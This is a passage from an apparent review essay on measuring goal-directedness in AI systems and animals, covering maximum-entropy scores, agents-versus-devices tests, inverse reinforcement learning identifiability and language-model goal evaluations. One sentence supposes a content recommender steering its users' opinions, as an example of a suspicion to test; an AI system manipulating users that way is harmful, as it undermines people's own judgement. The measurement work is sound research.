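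On 900 pairs of questions per model, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Some models strongly favoured the option in a particular position, first or second, and because the order was random, this habit also produces cycles. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions, but only −0.25 and not statistically significant for a second set of tasks drawn from real occupations. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include all models, because cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but part of the trend may then arise because more capable models choose by position less often, not because they have stronger preferences.

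Other work challenges the claim that one utility function is enough. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models for amounts of money instead of rankings. If a model estimates that a person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should also estimate that the person would pay $20 to swap the second for the first. The answers were so inconsistent that no single utility function could summarise them accurately. These were judgements about other people's preferences, so they don't directly contradict *Utility Engineering*. However, Andrews reports that Ajayi and colleagues found substantial incoherence when they stress-tested that work in 2026, and he considers the strength of its main finding contested.

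Some of the apparent incoherence may come from lapses. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models 15 kinds of choice task and fits a utility function together with two sources of error. One is the soft-optimal rule, and the other is a fixed chance of picking an option at random. With *n* options and a lapse rate λ, the probability of an option is

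(1 − λ) × soft-optimal probability + λ/*n*.

This combines the error models of MacDermott and colleagues and of Orseau and colleagues. It would suit the CliffWorld policies because the soft-optimal rule alone fitted their random mistakes badly.

### Language models with a known goal

To compare a model's result with what its own abilities would allow, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* calculates

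(actual result − random result) / (result expected from the model's abilities − random result).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks after measuring the blocks with an inaccurate ruler. The researchers first test how accurately the model measures a block when that is its only job, then simulate the tower it would build with that accuracy. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated ones 18 cm and the real ones 17 cm, the score would be 2/3, because the real towers were 2 cm taller than the random ones and the simulated towers were 3 cm taller.

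Most of the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests the score reflects a fairly general trait. Encouragement in the prompt improved performance but did not eliminate the shortfall. The score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that took too few measurements because its training had favoured short answers would therefore look weakly goal-directed, even if it was pursuing brevity very consistently.

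*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also starts from a known goal, but considers what the model seems to believe. The researchers used the probes that located the goal in GPT-OSS-20B's activations to reconstruct a rough map of the whole grid, then worked out the best moves on that map at each step. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been mistakes about where things were. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid.

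Overall, the reconstructed maps also predicted the model's moves less accurately than the real grid did. When the researchers altered activations, the moves changed only if they intervened in all layers at once. They have not yet shown that the model uses anything like these maps to choose its moves.

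## How the choice of candidate goals sets the score

The same behaviour can score high with one family of candidate goals and zero with another. The effect of adding goals to a family depends on how the measure combines the goals in that family.

### Taking the best candidate or the average

The maximum-entropy score and Afriat's cost efficiency index both use the candidate that fits best. Kosoy's definition also uses the best fit, but after applying a penalty for complexity. The agents-versus-devices test averages over the candidates. Reward sampling does too, because drawing reward functions at random amounts to averaging over all the functions that could have been drawn.

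The last column of the table supposes that the observer adds a function that rewards exactly what the system does.

| Measure | Rule | Adding goals that fit badly | Adding a made-to-measure function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy score | Best candidate | No change | Rises to the highest value any family can give |
| Agents versus devices | Weighted average | Falls | Rises, unless the function has a tiny weight |
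| Reward sampling | Average over random draws | Falls | Rises, the more so the more often the function comes up |
| Kosoy's definition | Best candidate after a charge | No change | Rises to about zero at most |
| Cost efficiency index | Best candidate | No change | Rises to 1 |

Orseau and colleagues gave each of their four balloons a weight of 1/4. If they had used 400 equally weighted goals, and the 396 new ones had predicted the triangle's path very badly, each balloon's weight would have been 1/400. The log-probability of the path under the agent mixture would then have dropped by ln 100 = 4.6 nats. For the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon, that log-probability was only 6.85 nats higher than under the devices, so the odds that it was an agent would have fallen from about 940 to 1 to about 9 to 1. With 3,800 goals, the same path would have given roughly even odds.

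Scores from reward sampling fall by the same factor. The mouse that goes right and then up to the cheese scored about 910 when the observer drew the random goal from nine squares. If the observer drew from 900 goals instead, and the mouse's policy was not optimal for any of the 891 added goals, the mouse would score about 9.1.

Adding an equally weighted candidate goal raises an average whenever the new goal predicts the record better than the old average did, and a single addition can reverse the result. With four candidate goals, the triangle that circled for 25 steps was clearly classed as a device, with a negative log-probability of 18.01 nats against 37.48 for the agent mixture. The 2018 definition lets a utility function depend on the full history of inputs and outputs, so an observer could add a fifth goal that rewards exactly the circling moves. By the formula for an unknown error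 rate, this goal gives the 25 moves a negative log-probability of ln 26 = 3.26 nats. Its weight of 1/5 adds 1.61, for a total of 4.87. The odds would then favour an agent by about half a million to 1.

Taking the best candidate avoids the dilution, but the number of candidates still matters if the observer has only a record of behavior. If a mouse moves at random, a predictor chosen in advance has a probability of at most *e*^(−*d*) of beating random guessing by *d* nats or more. For a lead of 3 nats, that is at most 5%. If the observer tries 400 predictors and keeps the best, the bound is 400 times as high, and the lead must be 9 nats to bring it back to 5%. The extra 6 nats are ln 400, the amount that averaging over 400 goals can deduct from the score. The best candidate's score doesn't include this deduction, so the reader has to make it.

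### Three mice and three families

Three versions of the mouse example show how much the score can depend on the family of candidate goals. In each, the mouse is on a line, with cheese on its left or right equally often. The first mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The second goes left 80% of the time, wherever the cheese is. The third always goes left when the cheese is on the left and chooses at random when it is on the right. The table gives their maximum-entropy scores in nats.

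| Mouse | Functions of getting the cheese | Functions of the mouse's direction | Functions of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Goes left 80% of the time | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Follows the cheese only to the left | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The first mouse goes left half the time overall, so a preference for one direction predicts its moves no better than chance. The second mouse gets the cheese half the time, so a preference for cheese predicts its moves no better than chance either. Someone who tested only for cheese would therefore call the first mouse goal-directed and the second aimless, while someone who tested only for direction would conclude the opposite.

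A function of both variables can assign 1 to eating the cheese on the left and 0 to everything else. This predicts the third mouse as well as possible, because it makes the left move certain when the cheese is on the left and leaves a tie when it is on the right. It scores 0.35, more than the other two scores combined. Simply pooling the cheese functions with the direction functions would not have done this, since the best function in the pool still scores 0.13.

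In the last column, the first two mice both score 0.19, so the family no longer separates a mouse that responds to the cheese from one that ignores it. The target variables, direction and success, together reveal where the cheese was, so a function of both can assign any value to any move in any situation.

### When only determinism is left

With a family this wide, the score stops measuring the pursuit of goals. Take any policy π and define the utility of action *a* in situation *s* as the logarithm of its probability, U(*s*, *a*) = ln π(*a* | *s*). For a single decision, the soft-optimal policy with β = 1 gives action *a* the probability

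exp(ln π(*a* | *s*)) / Σ exp(ln π(*a*′ | *s*)) = π(*a* | *s*),

because the sum in the denominator is the total probability of all the actions, which is 1. The model reproduces the policy exactly.

This also works for a series of decisions. At the last one, the soft value of every situation is the logarithm of that same total, ln 1 = 0. The decision before it then leads only to situations worth zero, so the same calculation applies there, and so on back to the start. No predictor can do better on average than the policy itself, and the score becomes

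score = Σ ln |D| − entropy of the policy.

This is the maximum possible score minus the policy's unpredictability, so it measures only how deterministic the system is. (If the policy never takes some action, ln 0 is minus infinity, but a very large negative number gives a score as close to this value as the observer likes.)

The logarithm is one of many functions that do this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that the reward functions with a given soft-optimal policy are exactly those of the form

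λ ln π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (expected *v* of the next state),

where λ is 1/β, γ is the discount on later rewards and *v* can be any function of the state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the result and uses a least-squares rule to pick one member of the class.

Real goals belong to the class too. For the mouse that follows the cheese 80% of the time, the utilities of +1 and −1 multiplied by β = ln 2 are 0.69 and −0.69. The logarithms of the mouse's two probabilities are −0.22 and −1.61. Each is 0.92 lower than the corresponding utility, and subtracting the same constant from every utility doesn't change the predictions. The liking for cheese and the made-to-measure function therefore fit the mouse's behavior equally well, and a search that reports the best fit could return either.

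A mouse gets the maximum of 1.39 nats per move from such a family whether it circles the pen forever, keeps pushing against the same wall or takes a fixed route to the cheese. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) mentions a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. An observer can say that this is its goal, and it would also get the maximum because its output never varies.

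Deterministic behaviour can even guarantee failure. McGregor and colleagues discuss the absent-minded driver, a classic problem in which the best strategy is to choose at random. In a simple version, the driver has to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember passing the first. Tossing a coin at each exit gets the driver home a quarter of the time, and no strategy does better. A driver who always turns off or always drives on never gets home. Yet the coin-tosser scores zero with any family of candidate goals, while the widest family gives both deterministic drivers the maximum score.

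McGregor and colleagues reach a similar result by a different argument. They prove that a behaviour is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs if and only if it is deterministic. A random behaviour cannot be uniquely optimal because it is a mixture of deterministic ones, which are also optimal whenever the mixture is. So when any goal can be attributed, their criterion only distinguishes deterministic behaviour from random behaviour.

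### A language model and its own text

MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A language model's actions are the tokens it writes, and its situation is the text so far, so functions of the text are the widest kind of family of candidate goals. Rewarding each finished text with the logarithm of the probability the model assigns it reproduces the model exactly.

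With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum score is ln 50,000 = 10.8 nats per token. Any model set to always write its most probable token reaches this maximum, even an untrained network with random weights. Letting the same model choose more freely among likely tokens lowers the score, even if it answers questions just as well.

Researchers who test language models on assigned tasks avoid this by scoring something other than the text. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* bases its score on results such as the height of a tower of blocks, so a model that does worse than random gets a negative score however predictable its text is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports the entropy of the model's moves separately from how far they are from optimal. Both were higher on the harder grids, so determinism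 would have been a fair guide to performance there. It would be a poor guide for a model that always walked into the nearest wall, because that model's moves would have zero entropy despite its poor performance.

### Cheese, this cheese and relief from hunger

Every goal can be described more or less specifically. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants cheese, mozzarella or one brand of mozzarella, and whether it eats to satisfy its hunger or to stop anyone else from having the cheese. The general problem is to distinguish a goal described by *n* conditions from one described by the same *n* conditions plus one more. They consider this very difficult without precise definitions of the goals.

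Under the maximum-entropy score, a family of goals about which cheese a mouse gets can never score lower than a family about whether it gets cheese, because the first family includes every goal in the second. Suppose a mouse chooses among four holes, one with cheddar, one with brie and two empty. A mouse that always takes cheese, choosing either kind equally often, scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 nats with both families. A mouse that always takes the cheddar scores 0.69 nats for whether it gets cheese and 1.39 nats for which cheese it gets. The higher score shows that the kind of cheese matters to the second mouse. If cheddar were the only cheese in the holes, the two families would give the same score, because the mouse would never choose between kinds of cheese.

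Hunger works similarly, except that the observer has to record whether the mouse is hungry as well as what it eats. Suppose a mouse on the left-right line always follows the cheese when it is hungry, which is half the time, and otherwise chooses at random. It gets the cheese 75% of the time, and it scores 0.13 for cheese and 0.35 for cheese eaten while hungry. These numbers are the same as the third mouse's, with hunger in place of the left-hand side.

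If two candidate goals predict the same behaviour in the situations tested, the difference between them does not affect the score. It does affect what an observer can conclude about how the mouse would behave in a new pen, where it might have to choose between eating the cheese now and keeping it for later.

Finer descriptions cause more trouble when the score averages over candidates. If the candidates are cheese and water, weighted equally, each has a weight of 1/2. If the observer instead lists 100 brands of cheese separately and weights all 101 candidates equally, the brands have a combined weight of 100/101 and water has 1/101. When the brands all predict the same moves, the longer list raises the score slightly if the mouse goes for cheese and lowers it by about 3.9 nats if the mouse goes for water.

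The score may also change if the observer records a decision in finer detail, as MacDermott and colleagues note. Suppose a mouse always gets the cheese, and the observer distinguishes nine headings to the left but only one to the right. The mouse picks at random among the headings that lead to the cheese. The goal improves on chance by only ln(10/9) = 0.11 nats when the cheese is on the left, but by ln 10 = 2.30 nats when it is on the right. The average is 1.20 nats, compared with 0.69 when the observer records only left or right. The mouse succeeds every time under both descriptions, but a mouse moving at random would go left nine times in ten under the finer description and half the time under the other.

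### Leaving variables out

The simplest remedy is to choose target variables that exclude the system's actions, and this is why the CliffWorld scores are meaningful. But this can hide a goal that depends on an omitted variable, and it is not enough if other variables record the actions. For example, if a mouse leaves footprints, the state of the floor records its moves, and a function of the footprints can reward any route.

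The same difficulty could arise in later work, where MacDermott and colleagues hope to look beyond behaviour by scoring a neural network with respect to utility functions that take its hidden states as input. A language model's hidden states carry information about the text it has already written. If they carry enough, a flexible function of them could reward the model for whatever it tends to write, and the score would again measure only determinism.

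### Charging for complexity

For the devices to stay ahead of the circling triangle, the function that rewards circling must have a weight below about one in 2.5 million, which means a penalty of just over 21 bits for being complicated. A list of approved moves for all 24 contexts takes 48 bits, so a penalty based on description length would restore the right answer if the function had to contain that list.

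A more convenient programming language might express the same function in 15 bits. Xu and Rivera, comparing their method with the 2018 one, write the weight of a function of ℓ bits as 2^(−λℓ). The observer has to choose the constant λ, which is unrelated to the λ in the reward formula. With the 15-bit function, the score would favor classifying the triangle as an agent by 4.4 nats at λ = 1, but as a device by 6.0 nats at λ = 2.

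When a system keeps meeting the same few situations, like the mouse that circles the pen, better predictions soon outweigh a one-off penalty for a more detailed function. For the third mouse, functions of both variables predict better than functions of the cheese alone by 0.22 nats per decision. If the more detailed function takes 10 extra bits (6.9 nats) to describe, it makes up for that penalty after 33 decisions.

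Language models are different because they constantly meet new text. Writing down the function that rewards each text by its log-probability could require specifying the whole model. With 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, that is 112 billion bits. Each token of output can add at most 10.8 nats to the score, so offsetting the penalty for such a long description would take over 7 billion tokens. A short goal that predicted even a small part of the model's behaviour would have the higher score long before then. The penalty also gives a sensible way to decide how specific a goal should be. If specifying cheddar takes one bit more than specifying cheese, that extra bit is offset by the first choice of a mouse that always takes cheddar, but never by the choices of a mouse that takes either kind.

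### Reporting several families

Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency requires a *reference frame*, which includes a principle for deciding what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. Restricting the candidate goals is one such principle, and preferring simple goals is another. Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary and leave open how to make it, though they suggest that predictive power might serve as a criterion. Predictive power alone could not settle the choice, because the widest family of candidate goals always predicts best.

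An observer with a definite question has a reason to choose some candidate goals over others. Someone who suspects a content recommender of steering its users' opinions already knows to use those opinions as the target variable. Functions of the recommendations themselves would not test that suspicion. The choice is much less clear when an observer wants to know whether a system has any goals at all.

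In that case, an observer can calculate scores for several families and publish them together. Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that any of these scores is objective, similarly urge researchers to emphasize their models' assumptions and apply the methods only in appropriate settings. For the three mice, the full table is more informative than any one column because it shows that the first responds to the cheese, the second to direction, and the third to a combination.

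The score from the widest family gives such a table a ceiling, since it is the most that any goal could predict. The first mouse scores 0.19 for cheese out of a possible 0.19, so a liking for cheese accounts for everything predictable about its behavior. The third mouse scores 0.13 out of a possible 0.35, so it has habits that a liking for cheese doesn't explain. A system that scored 0.13 out of a possible 0.13 would have the same score for cheese but no unexplained habits.

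Publishing only the highest-scoring family would undo the benefit, because the observer would be taking a maximum over the pooled families. With a short record, some family will fit by luck if the observer tries enough of them. The observer can guard against this by choosing the families beforehand, or by fitting the utility functions to one part of the record and calculating the scores on the rest.

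## Whether a degree can be given when no goal is singled out

A table of scores for several families of candidate goals may still leave open which goal a system has. The goal may be *unknown*, as when a mouse wants cheese and would ignore water, but the observer has only seen it in pens where the two lie side by side. Candidate goals are *tied* when they fit everything observed equally well. The mouse's goal would be *indeterminate* if nothing about the mouse, including its inner workings and what it would do elsewhere, made it true that it wants the cheese rather than the water. Ties concern the evidence, so when candidates are tied, the system's goal may be either definite or indeterminate.

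Wanting two things equally is different from having an indeterminate goal. Suppose the mouse always goes to the cheese and water when they are together, and goes to each half the time when they are on opposite sides. If both arrangements are equally common, assuming that the mouse likes only cheese predicts its moves 0.13 nats better than chance, and so does assuming that it likes only water. Assuming that it likes both equally predicts them 0.35 nats better than chance. The experiment therefore singles out a definite goal, which is to get either cheese or water. A system that changes goals over time, as Orseau and colleagues allow, also has a definite goal at each moment.

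If the goal is definite and the family contains it, the family's maximum-entropy score is an upper limit on the score for the real goal. This limit can be far too high, as it was for the larger goal regions in CliffWorld. If several candidates tie for the highest score, the observer can report that score without choosing between them. The formula gives the same number if the goal is indeterminate, because it does not depend on whether there is a fact about what the goal is. Whether that number is still a degree of goal-directedness is a philosophical question.

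### One score for every tied candidate

A system can be graded without identifying its goal when the candidate goals give the same score. Suppose cheese and water are placed together, on the left or the right, and a mouse goes towards them 80% of the time. It scores 0.19 nats for getting the cheese and the same for getting the water, so an observer can report 0.19 without guessing which one the mouse wants. The odds in the agents-versus-devices test can also be reported without guessing the goal.

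Candidate goals can have the same score even when they predict different behaviour. The mouse that follows the cheese only when the cheese is on the left scores 0.13 both for getting cheese and for its direction. When the cheese is on the right, the best cheese-based model gives a 3/4 probability of moving right, while the best direction-based model gives a 3/4 probability of moving left. Dennett allowed for such cases in *Real Patterns*, where he held that two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, without any deeper fact making one of them right.

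### Scores built from definite goals

One can object, however, that the scores still depend on definite goals. MacDermott and colleagues define a family's score as the highest score of any utility function in it, and each of those functions is completely specified. The agent mixture is a sum in which each term is calculated on the assumption that the system has one particular goal. Someone can know the height of the tallest person in a room without knowing who it is, but the room must still contain a particular person of that height. On this view, the measures show that an observer need not know the goal, but not that a system could be goal-directed without having a definite one.

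Whether a definition mentions goals cannot settle this, because the same number can sometimes be defined both with and without them. Economists can define Afriat's cost efficiency index without a utility function, as the largest fraction of the budgets at which the purchases stop conflicting with one another. The maximum-entropy score for the widest family can also be defined without goals, as the maximum score minus the policy's entropy, but that score no longer has anything to do with pursuing a goal. A definition without goals removes a logical obstacle, but someone still has to argue that it measures goal-directedness.

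Dennett would answer that the objection requires a kind of fact that no system has. If "it wants the cheese" and "it wants the water" would predict the mouse equally well in all circumstances, no further fact could make one right and the other wrong. This answer works only if predictive success is all there is to having a goal, and not everyone reads Dennett that way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature. A score would then measure how useful it is to talk of goals, and leave open whether the system has any. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), the usefulness of the stance is at least good evidence that a system really is an agent. On this reading, being an agent is a further fact beyond the usefulness that is evidence for it, so the objection stands.

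MacDermott and colleagues are closer to the second reading than Dennett's influence on them suggests. They warn that a system may be goal-directed without showing any evidence of it, and this warning makes sense only if there is more to goal-directedness than the score.

Others would look for the further fact in a system's mechanism. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that defining agency by behaviour is circular, because behaviour is then both the definition of agency and the evidence for it. Looking inside the system might well break some ties, but it would not break all of them if Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a goal need not be fully encoded there. They imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow.

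### Where all acceptable candidates agree

A less demanding reply borrows from the philosophy of vagueness. A mountain has no exact boundary, although a surveyor always calculates with one. Its height is the same for every reasonable choice of boundary, but its area varies. Similarly, the degree of goal-directedness could be determinate when every acceptable candidate goal gives the same score, even if there is no fact about which candidate is right. When the scores differ, the observer can give the range.

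This answers the objection about definite goals only if the observer can decide independently which candidates are acceptable. If "acceptable" just means "has the highest score in the family", all acceptable candidates have the same score by definition, so their agreement is uninformative. Kosoy's conjecture that highly goal-directed systems have nearly definite goals would also limit the problem, because only systems with low scores on her measure would then have indeterminate goals. For the other measures, results on what can be inferred about a reward function from behaviour show which rules for accepting candidates ensure that they all give the same degree.

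### Goals that share an optimal policy

One possible rule is to accept every reward function that makes the observed policy optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises this set exactly, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as follows. A policy π is optimal for the rewards R if and only if, for every action *a*,

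(P_π − P_*a*)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward in each state, γ is the discount on later rewards, and I is the identity matrix. P_π contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy, and P_*a* contains the corresponding probabilities for action *a*. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward from following the policy from there. The inequality therefore means that taking a different action for one step never leads, on average, to states of higher value than following the policy does.

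For a two-state system that stays in A and moves from B to A, the condition reduces to R(A) ≥ R(B). All functions with R(A) > R(B) represent the same preference on different scales, so the condition identifies the goal, except that it also allows indifference, where R(A) = R(B).

In larger environments the set contains goals that really differ, and their scores differ too. The mouse that always goes right, right, up, up scores 3.75 nats for a function that values only the cheese, 5.55 for the one that also rewards passing through the bottom right corner, and zero for the one that gives every square the same value. Its route is optimal for all three. If every function that makes the route optimal is acceptable, the degree is indeterminate, like the goal, because it could be zero or the maximum.

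### Charges and refunds

Another rule accepts every reward function that gives the same soft-optimal policy. Suppose a reward function subtracts 5 from a mouse's reward for each move into a doorway and adds the 5 back at the next step, with nothing subtracted on the last move. Every route still earns the same total as before, so the mouse has no reason to change its behaviour. The general form of this change, *potential shaping*, adds *v*(*s*) − γ × (expected *v* of the next state) to the reward in state *s*, the same terms as in Cao and colleagues' formula. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why shaping leaves the policy unchanged. A soft-optimal policy depends only on the differences in value between actions, and shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

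A reward function for nine squares with four moves each takes 36 numbers, one per move. A policy supplies only 27 independent numbers, three for each square, because the four probabilities have to add up to 1. That leaves nine numbers free, which are the soft values of the squares. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula by which, for a given policy, each choice of soft values corresponds to exactly one reward function.

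These ties do not affect the maximum-entropy score, so it can give a degree even when no goal is singled out. Shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged at every value of the rationality parameter β, so the original and shaped reward functions have the same predictors and the same score. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, apart from shaping, the only changes that preserve soft-optimal behaviour are changes to rewards in situations that never arise. Those changes cannot affect the score either, because it is an average over the situations a system meets.

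Restricting the family can remove even this freedom. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that a reward that depends only on the state is unique up to an added constant if only a constant *v* gives a shaping term that is the same for every action. The pen of nine squares meets this condition. From the top left corner the mouse can stay put, go right or go down, so the shaping term can be the same for every move only if *v* is equal on those three squares. The same reasoning applies to the other squares, so *v* must be equal everywhere. An observer who knew β and the exact probability of every move could therefore recover the value of each square, up to a constant. A mouse that never makes a mistake would reveal much less, because its behaviour shows which moves are best but not by how much.

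### Weak pursuit of one goal or strong pursuit of another

These results assume that the observer knows how the system turns its goal into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the whole policy then has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

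Behaviour puts no limit on the reward function, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and returns the observed policy. Among the possible splits are three extreme ones:

- a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything
- a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a function that gives 1 for each action the person in fact takes
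- an anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that function.

So the same behaviour could come from someone who wants nothing, someone who succeeds completely at every step, or someone who does as badly as possible at every step.

Simplicity does not rule out these extreme splits, because a short program can turn any correct split into each of them by working out the policy and then wrapping it in a trivial planner or reward function. In any reasonable programming language, the extreme splits are therefore almost as short as the shortest split. Another short program reverses the sign of both the planner and the reward, so simplicity does not distinguish a goal from its opposite either.

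Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the split most people would accept is longer, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They admit this part of the argument is mostly qualitative.

This ambiguity does threaten the degree. The earlier mouse, which always goes to cheese on its left and moves at random when the cheese is on its right, could be a half-hearted pursuer of cheese, which scores 0.13 nats. It could be a perfect pursuer of cheese on the left, which scores 0.35. Or it could want all cheese equally but be unable to smell anything on its right. Modeling it as a planner with that defect and cheese as its goal would also predict its moves 0.35 nats better than chance. Better experiments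 might reveal the defect in this case, but not in general, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even when the observer knows the whole policy.

The formal measures give definite answers because the planner is chosen beforehand. MacDermott and colleagues allow only soft-optimal planners. This rules out a planner that ignores its reward, except when the system really does act at random, but the ambiguity of sign remains. Orseau and colleagues assume a constant error rate. Their rival hypothesis is that the system is a device, which is in effect a planner that ignores the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices *normative assumptions* and believe that people share enough of them to agree about one another's motives. Anyone who reads a score as a degree of rationality relies on such an assumption.

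A score is safer when read only as predictive success. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the same result, makes a comparison with physics. If two theories make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability, and a physicist can use either. Two splits of the same policy are likewise interchangeable for someone who wants to predict the system, but not for someone who wants to help it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a helper does, some reward function compatible with the behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

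### Experiments that narrow the goal

Amin and Singh instead assume that the system always acts optimally, and prove that an experimenter who can redesign its environment at will can then identify its goal. They divide the ambiguity about the goal into *representational* ambiguity, which concerns the zero point and units of the rewards, and *experimental* ambiguity, which new environments can remove.

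In their example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value a square *y* that lies on the way. Moving the walls shows which is true. In one new maze, the agent's behavior shows that it values *y*, and in another it settles for *y*, four steps away, when *x* is eleven steps away.

The general method has two stages. In the first, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose within each pair between staying in one state and moving to the other. Each experiment tests many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar series of experiments finds the worst. In the second stage, every remaining state offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. Suppose a state is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for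 the best. The agent will stay when the gamble gives a 50% chance of the best state and will gamble when the chance is 75%, so the state is worth between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further experiment halves this range for all the remaining states at once. For nine states, four experiments find the best, four more find the worst, and seven measure the values of the rest to within a hundredth.

When experimenters can only build walls, progress is slower but still much better than with a single maze. Amin and Singh simulated agents on a 10-by-10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even the best single-maze method they tried misjudged some square's value by more than 5 on average.

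The result does not supply a degree, because it assumes that the system pursues its goal perfectly. Amin and Singh acknowledge that no number of experiments can rule out an agent that is indifferent to everything and happens to behave as if it had a goal. In the second stage, each choice only narrows a range, so no choice can contradict an earlier one. A system that chose by coin toss would therefore still produce a consistent table of values. To detect such a system, the experimenter would need to add choices whose outcomes the earlier ones already imply, as economists do when they look for conflicting purchases. The system would pass ten such tests, each between two options, with a probability of 1/1,024.

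According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Amin and Singh's assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models. They require the system to act optimally, see its whole environment, and carry its goal over perfectly to new environments.

### As-if agency

Some researchers accept from the start that goals are not unique. McGregor and colleagues study *as-if agency*. They ask whether one can treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether true agency requires more. Philosophers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, but even those who say it isn't can ask in what sense it behaves like one.

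In this framework, the system is a *transducer*. It produces an output with some probability, receives an input, and so becomes a new transducer with its own probabilities for the next output. The observer pairs it with a *teleo-environment*, which responds to the system's outputs with sensory inputs and a signal of success or failure that the system cannot see. The pairing is permissible if no other behaviour would give a higher probability of succeeding at least once. The teleo-environment represents both the system's goal and its beliefs, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

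An example from McGregor and colleagues shows how different two permissible descriptions of a system can be. On its first step, a system either succeeds, with probability 0.9, and enters room X, or fails and enters room Y. It cannot tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring success in X and action B would bring it in Y, but only the first success counts, so the best policy is to take action B. An observer can describe the system as believing that it is probably in X but no longer caring what happens there, or as certain that it is in Y. Nothing in the system's behaviour favours either description, and McGregor and colleagues see no need to choose. They regard the freedom to apply the intentional stance in several ways as a strength of their approach.

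The agents-versus-devices test assumes that the observer already has well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether anyone can in principle separate the two classes, because every system has some permissible description as an agent, if only a trivial one.

The doubt is justified if the observer may attribute any goals and beliefs. It is less damaging for graded measures, because a description is permissible only if the behaviour is fully optimal for it, and this has no degrees. Two systems can both have permissible descriptions even if a simple goal predicts almost everything one of them does and almost nothing the other does. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework lacks a way to rank descriptions as better or more natural, and that it leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance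 is more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the solution lies in studying agents with limited memory and computing power.

### Frames of reference

Abel and colleagues argue that agency as a whole is relative, not only goals. They take four conditions for agency from earlier philosophical work and argue that each depends on a choice the observer has to make.

An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, but when a person uses a stick, the agent could reasonably be the person alone or the person and the stick together. It must be the source of its own actions, unlike a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball, but whether a causal model locates that source in the system depends on which variables the model includes. It must have a goal, but any system with outputs has a trivial one. It must also adapt. A fixed rule that assigns a move to each square adapts if making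 different moves on different squares counts as a change of behaviour, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

The argument for relativity is convincing, but Abel and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary, since an observer with a definite question has reasons for making them. Their paper is also philosophical, and they leave to later work a mathematical definition of reference frames and a proof that agency depends on them.

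### A relation to a stated family

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively because, on Dennett's account, several attributions of goals to the same system can be equally valid if each successfully predicts its behavior in its own context.

They add a practical difficulty, which arises when two mice smell the same cheese and each chooses its move in light of the other's. The arrows between the two decisions then form a loop, which a causal Bayesian network does not allow. The alternatives they consider, mostly from game theory, either need strong assumptions about the mice or require far too much computation as the number of decisions grows. This is a serious limitation on calculating a score, but the score can be well defined even when it is impractical to compute. An observer can still score the first mouse by treating the second mouse's actual behaviour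 as part of the first's surroundings, though this leaves out how the second would react if the first behaved differently.

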